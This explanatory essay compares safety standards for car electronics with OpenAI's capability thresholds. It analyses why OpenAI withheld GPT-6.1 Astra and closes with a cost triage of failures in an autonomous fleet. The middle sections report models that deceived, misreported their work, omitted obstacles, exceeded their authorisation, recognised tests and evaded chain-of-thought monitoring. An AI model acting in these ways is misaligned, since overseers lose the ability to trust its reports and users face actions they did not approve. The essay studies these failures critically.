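The main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, uses three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3, where C3 means drivers would find it difficult or impossible to avoid harm.

In this standard, exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road. It does not count trips across a fleet, and it does not include the probability of the fault itself. If none of the three ratings is zero, engineers can find the required safety level by adding the three numbers:

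| Sum of the ratings | Required level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, the strictest |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | ordinary quality management |

Losing the brakes at motorway speed would usually rate S3, E4 and C3, for a total of 10 and level D. An equally deadly and uncontrollable failure that was dangerous only in a very rare situation would rate E1 instead of E4. Its total would be 7 and its level A, so rarity lowers the requirement but does not remove it.

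The level determines how carefully engineers must develop and check the system. It also sets targets for random hardware failures, which may violate the safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours at level D and less than once in 10⁷ hours at level C. As in aviation, software faults have no equivalent numerical target.

The ten-reading car's collisions fall mainly under a second standard, ISO 21448, because nothing in the car is broken. Its sensors' normal errors occasionally combine to cause a collision. Under ISO 21448, developers define an acceptable level of remaining risk and provide evidence that the car meets it. The standard does not set one limit for every car, so two companies could follow it and choose different limits.

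### Capability thresholds at OpenAI

OpenAI assesses severe risks from its models under its Preparedness Framework. The main thresholds, High and Critical, describe what a model can do, not how often it causes harm. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. It was also the first model that OpenAI released to the public at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems.

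In each of these cases, a model reached a threshold and OpenAI released it with added safeguards. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 system card that its safeguards were enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. That phrase doesn't specify a tolerable failure rate, whereas the aviation limits are numbers that an outsider could check a claimed probability against.

In an internal capability test on recently disclosed browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These percentages measure how often a model succeeds when it is trying to attack. To estimate harm after release, OpenAI would also need to know how many people will attempt attacks, how often its safeguards will stop them and how much damage a successful attack does.

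OpenAI also limits risk by restricting access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that advanced cybersecurity work would initially be available only to a group of testers. It then made the default restrictions stricter for GPT-6.2. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate vulnerability research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

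OpenAI does try to measure how often the model itself misbehaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from deployment simulation of internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra showed about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests an improvement, but the rate may still be unacceptably high. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

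A developer could use failure rates from difficult prompts as a warning sign, for example by investigating any rate that doubles between models, but these rates cannot supply the missing information.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and Codex. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking with the user.

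Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

The model was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which was an improvement. Jain described a trade-off in safety and alignment, which Mint presents as a choice between making the model more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions. If the extra persistence contributed to the unauthorised actions, the repair would have added a more serious failure than the one it fixed, but the reports do not establish that connection.

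Neither Rai nor Mint reports how often the model acted deceptively or without authorisation, or what limit it failed to meet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* also gives no figures for the higher rates of deception it reports. The model might therefore have exceeded its authority in one task in ten or one in 10,000.

Even the lower figure could justify withholding a model with many users. If agents performed a million tasks a day and exceeded their authority in one in 10,000, they would do so 100 times a day. If one in 100 of those actions deleted or exposed important data, there would be one serious incident a day. If none of the actions did harm, the same rate might justify only a warning to users and a later repair. Outsiders would therefore need to know the rate, the number of tasks and the severity of the actions to judge whether the model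 should be withheld.

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident that did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

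On 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant at first to attempts to get round their rules, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

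One reason OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was how the model communicated about its work, and failing to mention an obstacle is a similar problem. OpenAI may have judged the new failure less frequent or less harmful, or it may have trusted its safeguards more. Infobae reports that the company was still investigating the cause. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra was than the withheld model.

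GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. Its failure rate in use may therefore be higher even though its test scores are similar. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The concern is reasonable, but we can't work out from the change in test awareness how far the measured rates are from the real ones.

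### A triage of four failures

Suppose the company with 50,000 trips a day is about to launch its fleet, and testers have found four failures. An ordinary collision costs $300,000 on average. The company values each death in a large disaster at $10 million. It plans to send software updates to every car at once.

| Failure | Probability | Expected events a year | Harm per event | Expected loss a year |
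|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collision under conditions as extreme as ten errors of 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ per trip | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | $300,000 | practically zero |
| B. Any collision with errors that sum to more than 15 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per trip | 19 | $300,000 | $5.75 million |
| C. Car stops needlessly and delays its passengers | 1 in 2,000 trips | 9,125 | $10 | $91,000 |
| D. Faulty update disables the brakes of the whole fleet | 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.0001 | 200 deaths | $200,000 |

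Failure A needs no separate repair. The engineers should first simplify the example to check for a common fault behind it. In this car, they would find failure B, which includes A and is much more likely.

Failure B has the largest expected loss, and the better sensors would prevent most of it. The company should buy them if they cost less than about $5.4 million a year. Whether to delay the launch until they arrive depends on what the cars will replace. If human drivers would have five collisions per million of the same trips, they would have about 91 a year, compared with 19 for the fleet. Launching immediately, even with the old sensors, would prevent about 72 collisions a year. If human drivers would have only 0.5 collisions per million trips, the company should wait.

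Failure C is by far the most common, but repairing it could make things worse, because a car that stops less readily may also stop less often when it needs to. If the repair raised the collision probability by 0.02 per million trips, it would cause an extra 0.37 collisions a year, costing about $110,000, which is more than the entire $91,000 loss from needless stops. The company should not repair this failure until it has a repair that passes a test able to detect such a small increase.

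Failure D has a much smaller expected loss than B, but one event would kill about 200 people, and the estimate of one in 10,000 is hard to defend. The company could make the failure less severe by sending each update to 1% of the cars first and checking their brakes before updating the rest. A faulty update would then kill about two people instead of 200.

Suppose this system takes three months to build. Launching without it would have the lower expected loss, because three months of exposure to failure D would cost about $50,000, while keeping human drivers for that time would lead to about 18 more collisions, costing $5.4 million. This would hold even if the disaster were ten times more likely. But a rule that forbids any foreseeable failure capable of killing hundreds would stop the release.

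The company can avoid this choice by launching with remote updates switched off. For the first three months, mechanics can install each update on a few cars at a time and test the brakes before moving on. This would cost more in labour, but the fleet could start work immediately, and no single update could disable every car.
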